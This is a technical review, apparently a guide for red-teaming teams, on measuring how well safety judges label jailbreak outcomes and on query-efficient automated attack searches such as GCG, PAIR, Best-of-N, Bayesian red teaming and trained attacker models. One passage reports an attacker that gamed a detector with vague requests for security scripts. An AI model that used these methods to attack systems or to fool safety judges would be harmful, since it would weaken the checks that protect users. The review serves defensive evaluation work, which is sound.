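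Of the 128 answers that the reference judge labelled compliant, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 as evasions, the neighbouring category, and 32 as refusals. The rubric described evasion partly by style, listing fiction and educational overviews among its signs, and the small judges seem to have judged by style even when the substance was harmful. Small models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral had the same tendency. Size alone doesn't explain it, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Both gpt-oss models reason before they answer, while the failing judges gave one-word labels. Bin Safi did not test whether letting the small judges reason first would fix the problem.

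The reference judge probably missed harm too. Volunteers labelled 89 of the Gemma answers. After weighting to match the full set, their labels gave a compliance rate of 28.2%, compared with the reference judge's 14.9% on the same answers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 33 independent labels.

A team should first count how often a judge uses each label, because this is quick and needs no human labels. The check only catches a judge that rarely or never uses a label. It would have missed OpenAI Moderation's errors, because its total in Wan and colleagues' data was close to the human total.

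### Changing only the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on the same attacks and answers. The researchers used Garak, a popular open-source program that runs prepared attacks against a model and reports how many succeed. About 82% of Garak's built-in judges are rules, such as searches for particular strings. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, then had Grok 4.1 label the same answers.

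Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half the answers in six. They disagreed on 97% of answers in the "Misleading" category, so at least one of them must have been wrong on nearly half of those answers, whatever the right labels were.

Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a reference, without showing it the other labels. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's judges matched it on 72% of answers, and Grok matched it on 89%. Garak's judges did better than Grok in four categories, including one that tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, where they matched GPT-5.2 on 88% of answers, compared with 79% for Grok. Using Grok everywhere added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Replacing only the few judges where a switch would help most added $0.15 and raised the overall match from 72% to 81.9%.

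These accuracy figures measure agreement with another language model. If Grok and GPT-5.2 make similar mistakes, 89% overstates Grok's accuracy. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring about the overall figure. But the sample has only about eight answers for each of the 25 categories, too few to show which judge is better in any one of them.

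### One classifier and three small prompted judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used human labels throughout. The paper used 596 answers from the set that HarmBench's developers had made to validate their classifier. Three people had labeled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as the reference. About 45% of the answers were harmful by that standard. The last column here is calculated from Gao's figures.

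| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The ASR for the same answers therefore ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly always right when it flagged an answer, but it flagged only 47 of roughly 270 harmful answers, so the team can infer very little from an unflagged one.

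Gao tested only small open models, not frontier models, and had them answer yes or no to one short prompt that was not tuned. The results therefore do not show that prompted judges in general miss most harm. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o with a prompt that stated the criteria for harm agreed most closely with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

HarmBench's classifier also did much better in Gao's test than in Wan and colleagues', where its recall was only 56%. Gao used the validation set from the classifier's developers. Wan and colleagues wrote a different criterion and used requests from another dataset, and many of the misses were on requests for fake news and fake reviews. A team therefore can't assume that the recall reported in a paper will hold for its own search.

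Precision carries over even less well. Gao's figures imply a false positive rate of about 16%, so at a base rate of 5% the classifier's precision would drop from 0.835 to about 0.24.

Presentation can also affect the labels. *Know Thy Judge*, Gao, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in *Safer or Luckier?* all found that harmless differences in style or framing changed safety judges' verdicts.

### Auditing the judge on the search's own answers

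An audit should use answers from the search the team is running, with the same attacker and target models, including answers from late rounds. It also has to include answers that the judge did not flag, because labelling only the flagged ones measures the judge's precision but not how many harmful answers it missed.

Suppose a search produces 10,000 answers and the judge flags 300. The team labels a random 100 of the flagged answers and finds 60 harmful. It labels a random 200 of the unflagged answers and finds 2 harmful. Precision is about 60%. To estimate recall, the team has to scale each sample up to the group it came from:

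- harmful and flagged: 60% of 300 = 180
- harmful and unflagged: 1% of 9,700 = 97
- recall: 180 / (180 + 97) = 65%

Without the scaling, the team would report a recall of 60/62, or 97%. Even the correct estimate is rough. With 2 harmful answers in 200, the 95% interval for the harmful rate among unflagged answers runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to a recall between 94% and 34%. A team that can't collect more labels should publish that recall range.

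An audit can often find missed harm with less reading by running several judges and having people read the answers on which they disagree. Wan and colleagues' eight judges disagreed on 112 of 1,040 answers, so reading about a tenth of the answers would have found 39 of the 48 harmful ones. Judges can all miss the same harm, however, so the audit also needs a random sample of the answers that all of them passed. To estimate the total harm, the count from each group must be scaled by the fraction of that group that was read.

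People should label answers without knowing the judge's verdict, the attack or the target model. Otherwise they may defer to the judge, or expect more harm from an attack with a strong reputation. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a blind audit of 300 answers. The researchers withheld the model, the experimental condition and every judge's verdict, and asked people the same question they had asked the judge. They collected separate labels for refusal and for whether the text made sense. The second label helps because a judge can mistake a garbled answer for compliance.

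On the 97 answers with a stored verdict, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human consensus 94.8% of the time, and all five of its errors were false alarms. This overall figure doesn't show how much worse it did on a control condition, where it marked 32.3% of the answers as successful attacks and people put the rate far lower.

The audit should report precision and recall separately for each attack, target model and category of harm. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates from two recent safety judges differed by about 30% for two of the target models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were fairly good at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, but generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

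There will rarely be enough labels for every combination of attack, model and category. Five attacks, four models and six categories make 120 combinations, so 300 labels would give each two or three. Reporting results separately by attack, by model and by category is more realistic, with the number of labels beside each figure. If people confirm 15 of 20 flagged answers from one attack, precision is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 89%.

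Anyone repeating the audit will also need the judge's prompt, model version, temperature and cutoff. Even with all of these fixed, a prompted judge may label the same answer differently from run to run. Bin Safi's reference judge gave inconsistent labels to 12.1% of one set of 900 answers over three runs. The overall compliance rate moved by only 0.4 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out. This instability has little effect on a total over 900 answers, but it matters when a team is deciding whether a single find is real.

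### Judges on answers that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, has 6,642 human labels, far more than the other audits discussed so far. The researchers used 100 of HarmBench's 400 test behaviours to attack four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B.

They used five attacks. Direct prompting sends the unchanged harmful request several times. GCG searches for extra text that makes the target more likely to comply, and GCG-REINFORCE adds a judge's score to that search. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Best-of-N tries many random variations and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful.

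Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts on one request, and most fail, so it was impractical for people to label every answer. The researchers ran a trained version of StrongREJECT on all the answers and had people label only those it flagged. Labellers rated each answer from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance. Answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, including partial compliance and instructions that would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

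The study tested three kinds of distribution shift:

- attack shift, because attacks can produce distorted text unlike the judge's training examples
- model shift, because each target model has its own style
- data shift, because some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence

Four trained judges then labelled 2,746 of the answers. These included equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each attack on each model, so random guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's classifier scored 45% on direct prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on direct prompts to the larger Gemma. Average accuracy across all judges and behaviours was 57% according to the text but 53% according to a figure caption.

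Moving the cutoff would not have helped much. The researchers checked this with the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

The judge's errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. It dropped because its many samples had produced many false alarms.

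Combining judges did not solve the problem. Their average scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings, and on several behaviours the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. One judge was right on 54% of answers overall but only 17% of those that all the other judges got wrong, so the judges were clearly making many of the same errors.

Their proposed remedy is ReliableBench, a subset of 41 behaviours that are easier for judges to label. Average accuracy on it is 70%. The researchers appear to have chosen the behaviours using the same labels that produced this figure, so it is probably somewhat too high. ReliableBench also leaves out more than half of the behaviours because they are harder to label, but a team still needs to know whether its model produces those harms.

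### How far the coin-flip result goes

The paper's main claim is that judges do "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in red-teaming. That is true of the answers it tested, but StrongREJECT had already flagged all of those answers as harmful. The sample therefore left out the easy refusals that make up most of a search and included many harmless answers that at least one judge had wrongly flagged.

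For example, suppose the cooking assistant gives 1,000 answers. A first judge flags 100 of them, and 20 of those contain a recipe. A second judge labels all 900 unflagged answers correctly. Among the 100 that the first judge flagged, it recognises 12 of the 20 recipes and wrongly flags 40 of the other 80 answers.

| Answers used to test the second judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 95% |
| The 100 flagged answers, balanced between harmful and harmless | 55% |

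The 95% is misleading too, since only 12 of the second judge's 52 flags are real recipes.

Tests on less selective samples give much higher accuracy. HarmBench's classifier scored 90.1% in Gao's data and 88.3% on the 400 answers in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, which included refusals. That study's second dataset had no refusals, and only 73 of its 330 answers were successful attacks. StrongREJECT's rubric still scored 93.0% there, while a judge that labelled every answer harmless would have scored 78%. Removing refusals therefore doesn't by itself reduce judges' accuracy to chance. Selecting answers that another judge had flagged probably lowered accuracy more, especially since the judges share many errors.

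Part of the gap may also come from different definitions of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts heavily hedged, partial help as harmful, while HarmBench's classifier requires an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. Some of what the study records as judge error could be disagreement about what counts as harmful.

The preprint also appears to swap two percentages. It lists 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts also fit the paper's statement that labels become rarer from 1 to 5. If so, people rejected nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT flags they checked. That share depends on how many answers came from each attack, so StrongREJECT's precision can differ in other searches.

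Errors in the human labels may also have lowered the scores, but they can't explain scores in the fifties. If people had mislabelled 5% of the harmless answers and 5% of the harmful ones, a perfect judge would still have scored about 90% on the balanced sample.

The study gives good reason to doubt that one trained judge can reliably check another's flags. All four judges it tested were open classifiers, so it provides little evidence about frontier models used as judges with detailed prompts.

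### Tuning a judge on too few labels

If a judge does badly in an audit, rewriting its prompt and repeating the audit with a small set of labels can raise its score without making it a better judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example from outside safety. A language model rated the quality of code directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi adjusted its prompt using 15 of them. With the final prompt, the model's scores exactly matched the reference labels on 80% of those 15 directories, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

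If the 54 directories included the original 15, agreement on the new ones may have been even lower than 51.9%. Agreement of 80% on 15 directories is 12 matches, and 51.9% of 54 is 28, which would leave 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%. However, only 15 of the 54 directories had human scores. Another model, which Wahi's team had tuned to match people, labeled the rest, so the change in labels could explain part of the drop. Chance also plays a part with so few examples, since the 95% interval for 12 out of 15 runs from about 55% to 93%.

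Before that, four rounds of rewriting the rubric had produced no improvement on the full set. The best result came from having the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of five directories. This change is easy to make and worth trying, but there is little evidence for it.

Choosing the best of several judge prompts can inflate its measured accuracy. If a team tries ten prompts that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the best of the ten will score about 87% on average on 15 labelled answers and about 76% on 150. Real prompts tend to make similar mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with every new version the team tries.

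The team can guard against this by keeping some labels out of the tuning. With 300 labelled answers, the cooking company might use 100 to write the prompt and choose the cutoff, then test the finished judge once on the other 200. All the answers to one request and its close variations should go into the same group. Otherwise, the test will include near-copies of answers the team has already used. If the team changes the prompt again after seeing the test result, those 200 labels become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones.

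## Searching from few examples and few queries

Once the team has checked its judge, it can choose a search method. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts automated methods by the harm guidance they receive, the number of attacking agents, and whether they fine-tune a model. Sorting by what each method needs at the start is more useful for a team with few examples.

| Starting material | Typical method | Scored answers needed first | Common weakness |
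|---|---|---|---|
| A written description | A model writes attacks from the description alone | None | Attacks may drift away from the intended harm |
| A handful of seeds | A model writes more attacks like the seeds | None, if people chose the seeds | The search stays close to the seeds |
| A pool of candidate inputs | A statistical model picks which input to try next | A small random sample | Failures unlike anything in the pool are out of reach |
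| Thousands of scored attempts | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Thousands, though the search can generate them itself | The attacker repeats a few successful patterns |

The sequence goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), which tested a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, for offensive answers. One language model wrote the questions and a classifier labelled Gopher's answers. They first had the question-writing model work from no examples (zero-shot generation) and from a few (few-shot generation). They then trained it on questions that had worked (supervised learning) and rewarded it for each new success (reinforcement learning). All four methods drew out many offensive answers. Google DeepMind (2022) noted in a summary of the work that some methods produced more diverse questions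 than others.

"Few-shot" can be a misleading name here. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains that each prompt contains only five examples, but the method draws them from a large pool of questions, favouring those whose answers the classifier scored as most offensive. The target therefore has to answer every question in the pool before the method writes anything new, so a pool of a million questions requires a million queries.

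A team working from only a handful of seeds can write them by hand. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) did this in a search for weaknesses in a small vision-language model's abilities, rather than its safety. The 13 initial seeds, drawn partly from an analysis of the model's earlier errors, steered the search towards weaknesses the researchers already suspected, so it didn't use its first rounds to rediscover them. The model running the search could rerank, rewrite or drop the seeds, and it did all three over 300 rounds.

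Reinforcement learning can start without good attacks, but it needs many scored attempts. According to *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), methods that refine prompts without training an attacker depend heavily on good handwritten starting prompts. Trained attackers don't, but they tend to repeat whatever has earned high rewards.

### Bayesian red teaming

Lee and colleagues developed Bayesian red teaming to find many different failures when each query to the target costs money. The method starts with a pool of questions written by people or a language model and uses the results so far to choose which question to send next.

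The method first sends a random sample of questions from the pool to the target. A classifier scores each question and answer from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counts as a failure. The method then fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried question using little compute. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which bases its prediction on the scores of similar questions. It also gives a standard deviation, which is larger for questions unlike any already tried.

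An acquisition rule turns these predictions into a choice. Lee and colleagues used expected improvement:

EI(u) = E[max(L(u) − L⁺, 0)]

L(u) is the value of trying question u, and L⁺ is the threshold it has to beat. A question can have a high expected improvement because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. The method caps past scores at 0 when it sets the threshold, so finding one terrible answer doesn't raise the threshold for later questions. This suits a search for many failures better than a search for the single worst one.

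The value L(u) also includes a diversity term:

L(u) = score(u) − λ × overlap(u)

Self-BLEU measures the overlap and is higher when the texts in a set share more words and phrases. The set here is the new question and the questions that have already produced failures. If the successful questions become too alike, the method raises λ, which increases the penalty for overlap. If they are more varied than necessary, it lowers λ.

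The method sends questions in batches of ten, adds the new scores to its records and refits the surrogate. A second version also replaces individual words in the chosen question, so it can try close variants that are not in the pool.

These are some of the results for BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with three billion parameters, using a pool of one million generated questions. Each method selected and tested 20,000 questions. A lower Self-BLEU score means the successful questions were more varied.

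| Method | Total queries to the target | Tests flagged as failures | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 20,000 | 0.8% | 51.6 |
| Bayesian, choosing from the pool | 20,000 | 10.3% | 50.8 |
| Few-shot generation (OPT-1.3B) | 1,020,000 | 7.4% | 49.6 |
| Supervised learning | 1,020,000 | 12.0% | 58.9 |
| Bayesian, with word changes | 20,000 | 39.1% | 48.6 |

The version with word changes found about 7,800 flagged questions, compared with 160 for random choice. Sorting questions by classifier rating is much simpler and can sometimes compete. On another pool, Lee and colleagues picked the 20,000 questions that the classifier rated most offensive, before the chatbot had answered any. The classifier flagged 41.5% of those tests, compared with 11.4% for the Bayesian method without word changes or these ratings. A team with a classifier that takes little compute should try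 this sorting first.

The figures also depend on the classifier. It scored the question and answer together, so an offensive question could raise the score of a mild answer. When Lee and colleagues removed questions that the classifier already rated offensive, the best version's rate on the million-question pool fell from 41.2% to 15.6%, still far above the 0.6% for random choice. No person checked the flagged answers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some may be false positives. They suggest raising the threshold or having people score some of the answers.

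### One round by hand, and one wrong label

The cooking company has tried two questions. Question A, "What should I bake for a birthday?", produced a chocolate cake recipe and scored 1. Question B, "Why won't my oven heat up?", produced harmless advice and scored −1.

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the surrogate predicts a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for a question unlike anything it has seen. A and B have nothing in common. If a new question has similarity a to A and b to B, its predicted score and standard deviation are:

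mean = a × score(A) + b × score(B)

standard deviation = √(1 − a² − b²)

For example, the question "Any ideas for a party dessert?" has a similarity of 0.6 to A and 0 to B. Its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. It shares few words with A, so its overlap is 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the diversity term subtracts 0.05, leaving a mean of 0.55.

If the bar is 0, the expected improvement for mean m and standard deviation s is m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s), where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. For the party dessert question this gives 0.55 × 0.754 + 0.8 × 0.315 = 0.67. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with A wrongly labelled harmless.

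| Next question | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Overlap with A | EI, correct labels | EI, leak at A missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should I bake for my son's birthday? | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Any ideas for a party dessert? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.67** | 0.10 |
| Can I freeze soup? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| Why is my oven smoking? | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With correct labels, the search's next query is about party desserts. Without the diversity term, it would have been about the son's birthday, which is almost the same question as A.

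When the leak is missed, the search moves to a question about soup. The scores for the two baking questions drop to 0.10 and 0.03, although those questions are the most likely to produce another recipe. The search may not return to baking until it has used much of its budget on other topics.

A false alarm has the opposite effect. Suppose the judge labels A correctly but wrongly flags the oven advice at B. The smoking oven question then has an expected improvement of 0.69, even after a small penalty for sharing words with B. That puts it at the top of the list, so the company would use its next query on oven repairs.

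The surrogate can allow for wrong labels through a noise term. If the noise variance is 1, as large as the surrogate's initial uncertainty about a score, each label shifts the predictions half as far. After the missed leak, the birthday question's expected improvement would be 0.17 instead of 0.03, so the search would be less likely to abandon it. But the surrogate also learns less from correct labels. If both labels were right, the noise term would lower the party dessert question's value from 0.67 to 0.50.

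The noise term doesn't help with systematic errors, which the surrogate would learn to seek out as if they were real failures.

Something similar has happened with real data, although outside red-teaming. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a surrogate to choose the examples for measuring a model's performance. The method failed with a 70-billion-parameter surrogate on SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment. Among the 136 examples whose labels had the lowest probability under the tested model, 67% were mislabelled. Removing all 136 fixed the problem. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate had worked without any filtering.

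That remedy would be risky in red-teaming. About 45 of the 136 removed examples had correct labels, and in a search for rare failures, an example with a surprising but correct label may be what the team wants to find. Having a person read the examples with surprising labels would be better.

### Later ways of saving queries

Lee and colleagues tested chatbots that are now several generations old, and 20,000 queries is a lot if each involves a large model or a long task. Later methods still learn where to search next, but they often choose among different kinds of options.

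*Red-Bandit* (2025) chooses among attack styles instead of individual questions. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, which means dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown success rates. The method did better than existing ones when it had enough queries to try the styles first, so it loses much of its advantage with very few queries. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies which attack from a fixed library to try next. It also counts the resources used to make that choice, which could exceed the resources saved if a large model has to consider every option.

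The closest successor is a Google DeepMind system described in *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It also uses a Gaussian process, but first trains it on the results of other models. If those models failed on the same kinds of question as the new one, the Gaussian process can make useful predictions before the new model has answered anything. The training also estimates how noisy the scores are.

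ProEval can pick likely failures from a pool or give them to a language model as examples for writing new tests. Huang and colleagues found that the new tests often copied the subject of the examples, so a search that started with a question about counting apples produced more questions about counting apples. So they had the system choose a topic separately and asked the language model to write tests on that topic with the same pattern of failure.

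In the reported experiments, each method had 100 attempts to find wrong answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. ProEval found failures at two to five times the rate of other methods that generate tests with a language model, and with better diversity. The experiments didn't test whether it finds harmful answers at the same rate, and harmful answers are harder to label than mathematical errors.

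ProEval needs few queries to the new model because it uses many labels from earlier models. A company testing its first assistant for a new harm may not have such labels. The labels also have to come from suitable models. When Huang and colleagues used ProEval to estimate a model's overall error rate, a poor choice of source models increased the estimate's error by up to 100 times.

### Training an attacker from written goals

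A team can also have a language model write the examples. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an attacker model that takes a goal in plain language, such as getting a model to write insults. They wanted to train it without a ready-made evaluator for each goal and have it work on goals that weren't in its training data.

For each goal, a large Qwen model wrote specific examples and general ways a user might disguise such a request. It also wrote a rubric of five yes-or-no questions for deciding whether an answer fulfilled the goal. The researchers combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 training prompts for the attacker, each an instruction to write one attack.

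The attacker was a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. It sent each attack to a target model, and a judge applied the rubric to the answer. The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one, and −0.2 for output from which the program couldn't extract an attack. The target model generally worked better as the judge than a separate small model did.

The researchers took their goals from garak, the program whose judges Erez and colleagues compared with Grok. The training goals were mostly offensive content, such as profanity and threats. The held-out goals were mainly about code, including malware and programs that import nonexistent packages. For the held-out goals, the researchers used garak's detectors to check whether an attack had worked. The attacker had never received rewards from these detectors, so it couldn't have learned their particular errors.

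| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Attacker with the best validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals, judged by rubric | 33.9% | 85% |
| Held-out goals, judged by garak | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The gain on held-out goals was much smaller, 8.5 percentage points compared with 51. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, but a team choosing by validation score wouldn't have picked it, so 29.4% is the fairer estimate of what the team could expect. Success on some held-out goals peaked before training ended, possibly because the attacker had begun to overfit to the training goals.

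Some held-out goals had a success rate of zero both before and after training because the generated prompts didn't quite match what the detector checked for. For instance, one detector checked for a link inside an image, but the prompts didn't make clear that an image was required. A team would need to check the generated examples against its own definition of the harm before using them.

The detectors made mistakes too. The malware detector only checked whether an answer contained code, and it missed some programming languages. Padmakumar and colleagues found answers that it wrongly passed, and others where the target had refused the exact request but supplied related code. No human labels show how often either happened.

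Training didn't make the attacks more diverse. Successful attacks from the untrained model were, on average, slightly more varied than those from the best of the trained models. In one set-up, adding a reward for diversity improved both diversity and success on held-out goals, though success on the training goals fell slightly. With the settings that had otherwise worked best, training collapsed when this reward was added.

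In earlier experiments, the researchers trained an attacker on one goal at a time, with a single garak detector supplying the reward. That attacker sometimes just repeated the example in its prompt. For malware, it learned to ask vaguely for a security script, which got some code and satisfied the detector. The researchers found no significant cases of such behavior in the version with many goals, and suggest that the detailed prompts and varied rubrics prevented it. But they changed several things at once and looked for the problem by reading samples, so it's hard to tell which change helped or whether rarer cases remain.

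The method needs very little human input, but it doesn't show that an attacker can learn from a few examples, because it replaces human examples with tens of thousands of synthetic ones. It also replaces human labels with a judge that follows a synthetic rubric. If the large model represents the harm incorrectly, the same error may appear in both its examples and its rubric.

### Starting from risk categories

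Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, also begin with written descriptions, but they don't train an attacker. Their system takes the name of a risk category, such as "hate speech", and uses a language model to break it into more specific harms and situations. It writes test cases for these and applies attacks chosen from a library. It records which attacks and combinations have worked and uses that record to choose later attacks.

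A separate step checks whether each revised test case is still about the original risk, and replaces it if it isn't. This could catch some of the drift that kept NVIDIA's attacker from ever succeeding on certain goals.

Besides the category name, the system starts with a library of attacks. People designed the first four, and a second agent added eight more after reading research papers. To enter the library, an attack had to succeed on enough of a set of existing HarmBench requests. A team working on an unusual harm would still have the library, but might have no similar set of requests for testing new attacks.

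Zhou and colleagues compared the system with other attacks on 240 HarmBench requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the number of model calls for each request:

| Method | Attack success rate | Calls per request | Calls during development |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | None listed |
| TAP | 60% | 762 | None listed |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 |

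AutoDAN-Turbo uses fewer calls per request, but it would need thousands of requests to make up for the calls used to develop it. It also scored higher on GPT-4o, at 76% compared with 69% for AutoRedTeamer. The requests in this comparison were already written, so it shows how well the system chooses attacks but not how well it works from a category name.

Zhou and colleagues used AutoRedTeamer to generate test cases from the names of 314 risk categories, then compared them with AIR-Bench, a set of prompts that people had curated for the same categories. On one Llama 3 model, the success rate was 21% with AIR-Bench and 90% with AutoRedTeamer. Part of the difference is because AutoRedTeamer could revise its prompts after seeing the target's answers, while AIR-Bench's prompts were fixed.

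Their claim to match the diversity of human prompts is less certain. It rests mainly on a plot of successful test cases from three randomly chosen categories. In the plot, the system's cases are spread about as widely as the human ones. This can show that the prompts differ from each other, but not whether they cover all the important ways a model can fail.

### How few seeds narrow the search

A search that starts from one leaked birthday cake recipe may never test a request to translate a French recipe, even if that request gets a recipe out of the assistant every time. A long list of successful prompts can hide this gap, because many of them may expose the same failure in different words.

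In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the seeds matter. They searched for six kinds of failure in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, then repeated the search with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Confirmed failures | Categories covered | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
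| Random seeds | 35 | 5 of 6 | Not given |
| Seeds without quality control | 31 | 4 of 6 | Not given |
| No seed collection | 28 | 4 of 6 | Not given |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |

The last row shows the search without a requirement to cover every category. It found nearly as many failures and its diversity score hardly changed, but it covered only two categories. Diversity measures how much the prompts differ, so a search can score well by varying its attacks on a single kind of weakness. A team should therefore report coverage separately.

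The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because the paper gives two results for what should be the same version. For the full method without its mutation step, one table lists 35 failures and another lists 42.

Chance can have an even larger effect. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran a red-teaming search five times with the same settings, changing only the starting value of the random-number generator. One configuration averaged 4.6 finds per run, but a single run produced 16 of the 23 finds and the other four produced seven in total. A team that compares two sets of seeds with one run each could easily pick the worse set.

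The diversity measure also matters. Zheng and colleagues cite later work that improved on Casper and colleagues' diversity term by directly comparing the meanings of the attack prompts. Their own benchmark, *RedRFT*, excludes gibberish before scoring diversity, because random strings of words differ greatly from each other but the team learns little from them.

Wrong labels can make both measures look better than they are. Wei and colleagues count a category as covered once the detector's score for a single attempt passes a threshold. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 200 harmless answers in a category will produce at least one false flag 87% of the time. The search might then treat that category as finished without having found a real failure. A person should confirm at least one failure in a category before it is counted as covered.

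### Holding out known failures

The team can test coverage directly by keeping some known failures out of the seeds and checking whether the search finds them. It should hold out whole kinds of failure, because if one birthday cake leak is a seed, finding another that was held out is weak evidence of coverage.

Say the cooking company knows of 14 ways to get the recipe. It uses four as seeds and holds out ten. Before the search, it sends the held-out inputs to the current assistant and finds that only eight still work. The judge then flags six of those eight leaks. The search rediscovers three of these six.

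| Held-out failures | Number |
|---|---|
| No longer work on the current assistant | 2 |
| Still work, but the judge misses them | 2 |
| Judge flags them, but the search does not find them | 3 |
| Search finds them | 3 |

The search found half of the known failures that it could have found and recognised. Without the two checks, the company would conclude only that it finds 30% of known failures. More queries or different seeds might help with the three failures the search missed, but the two that the judge missed require a better judge, because the search could have produced those leaks many times and discarded them.

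The company should decide in advance what counts as rediscovery. "Any leak through translation" is a reasonable rule, but requiring the same wording would be too strict. The result is only a rough guide, because three out of six has a 95% interval of about 12% to 88%. Repeating the search with different kinds of failure held out gives more data from the same 14 failures.

This test probably overstates coverage, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. Known failures may be easier to find than the rest, since somebody has already found them. If they are public, the training data of the language model writing the attacks may also include them.

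### Few seeds and wrong labels together

No published experiment appears to vary the number of seeds and the label error rate together. Wei and colleagues changed the seeds and the detector separately, and only on one main target. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* shows that wrong labels can mislead a surrogate, but it used a large dataset and did not study the search for attacks.

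The two problems probably make each other worse. Suppose each seed has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. On average, a fifth of the seeds will be wrong however many there are, but a search with fewer seeds is more likely to be badly misdirected. With one seed, there is a 20% chance that the whole search starts from something that isn't the harm. With five, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 6%, and with 25 it is well under 0.1%.

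Errors in the judge's feedback may have a different effect because they continue throughout the search. More seeds could help by giving the search other places to look after the judge misses a leak. They could also make little difference if the judge consistently misses a large class of leaks or always flags one kind of answer.

An experiment could test this by running the same search with 5, 20 and 80 seeds, and with 0%, 10% and 20% of the feedback labels deliberately flipped. Five runs of each combination would take 45 searches, or 45,000 queries at 1,000 per search. People would then count the distinct failures they could confirm. A second set of runs could limit the errors to one kind of answer, which would be closer to how judges fail in practice. Until someone runs such an experiment, a team can't look up how many extra seeds would make up for a less accurate judge.

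## Stopping the search from exploiting the judge's errors

Keeping the highest-scoring of many attempts turns rare judge errors into reported failures, even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

### Many attempts, one false flag

Let p be the probability that a single answer is really harmful, r the judge's recall and e its false positive rate. The earlier formula for the flagged share then gives the chance that the judge flags the answer:

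q = r × p + e × (1 − p)

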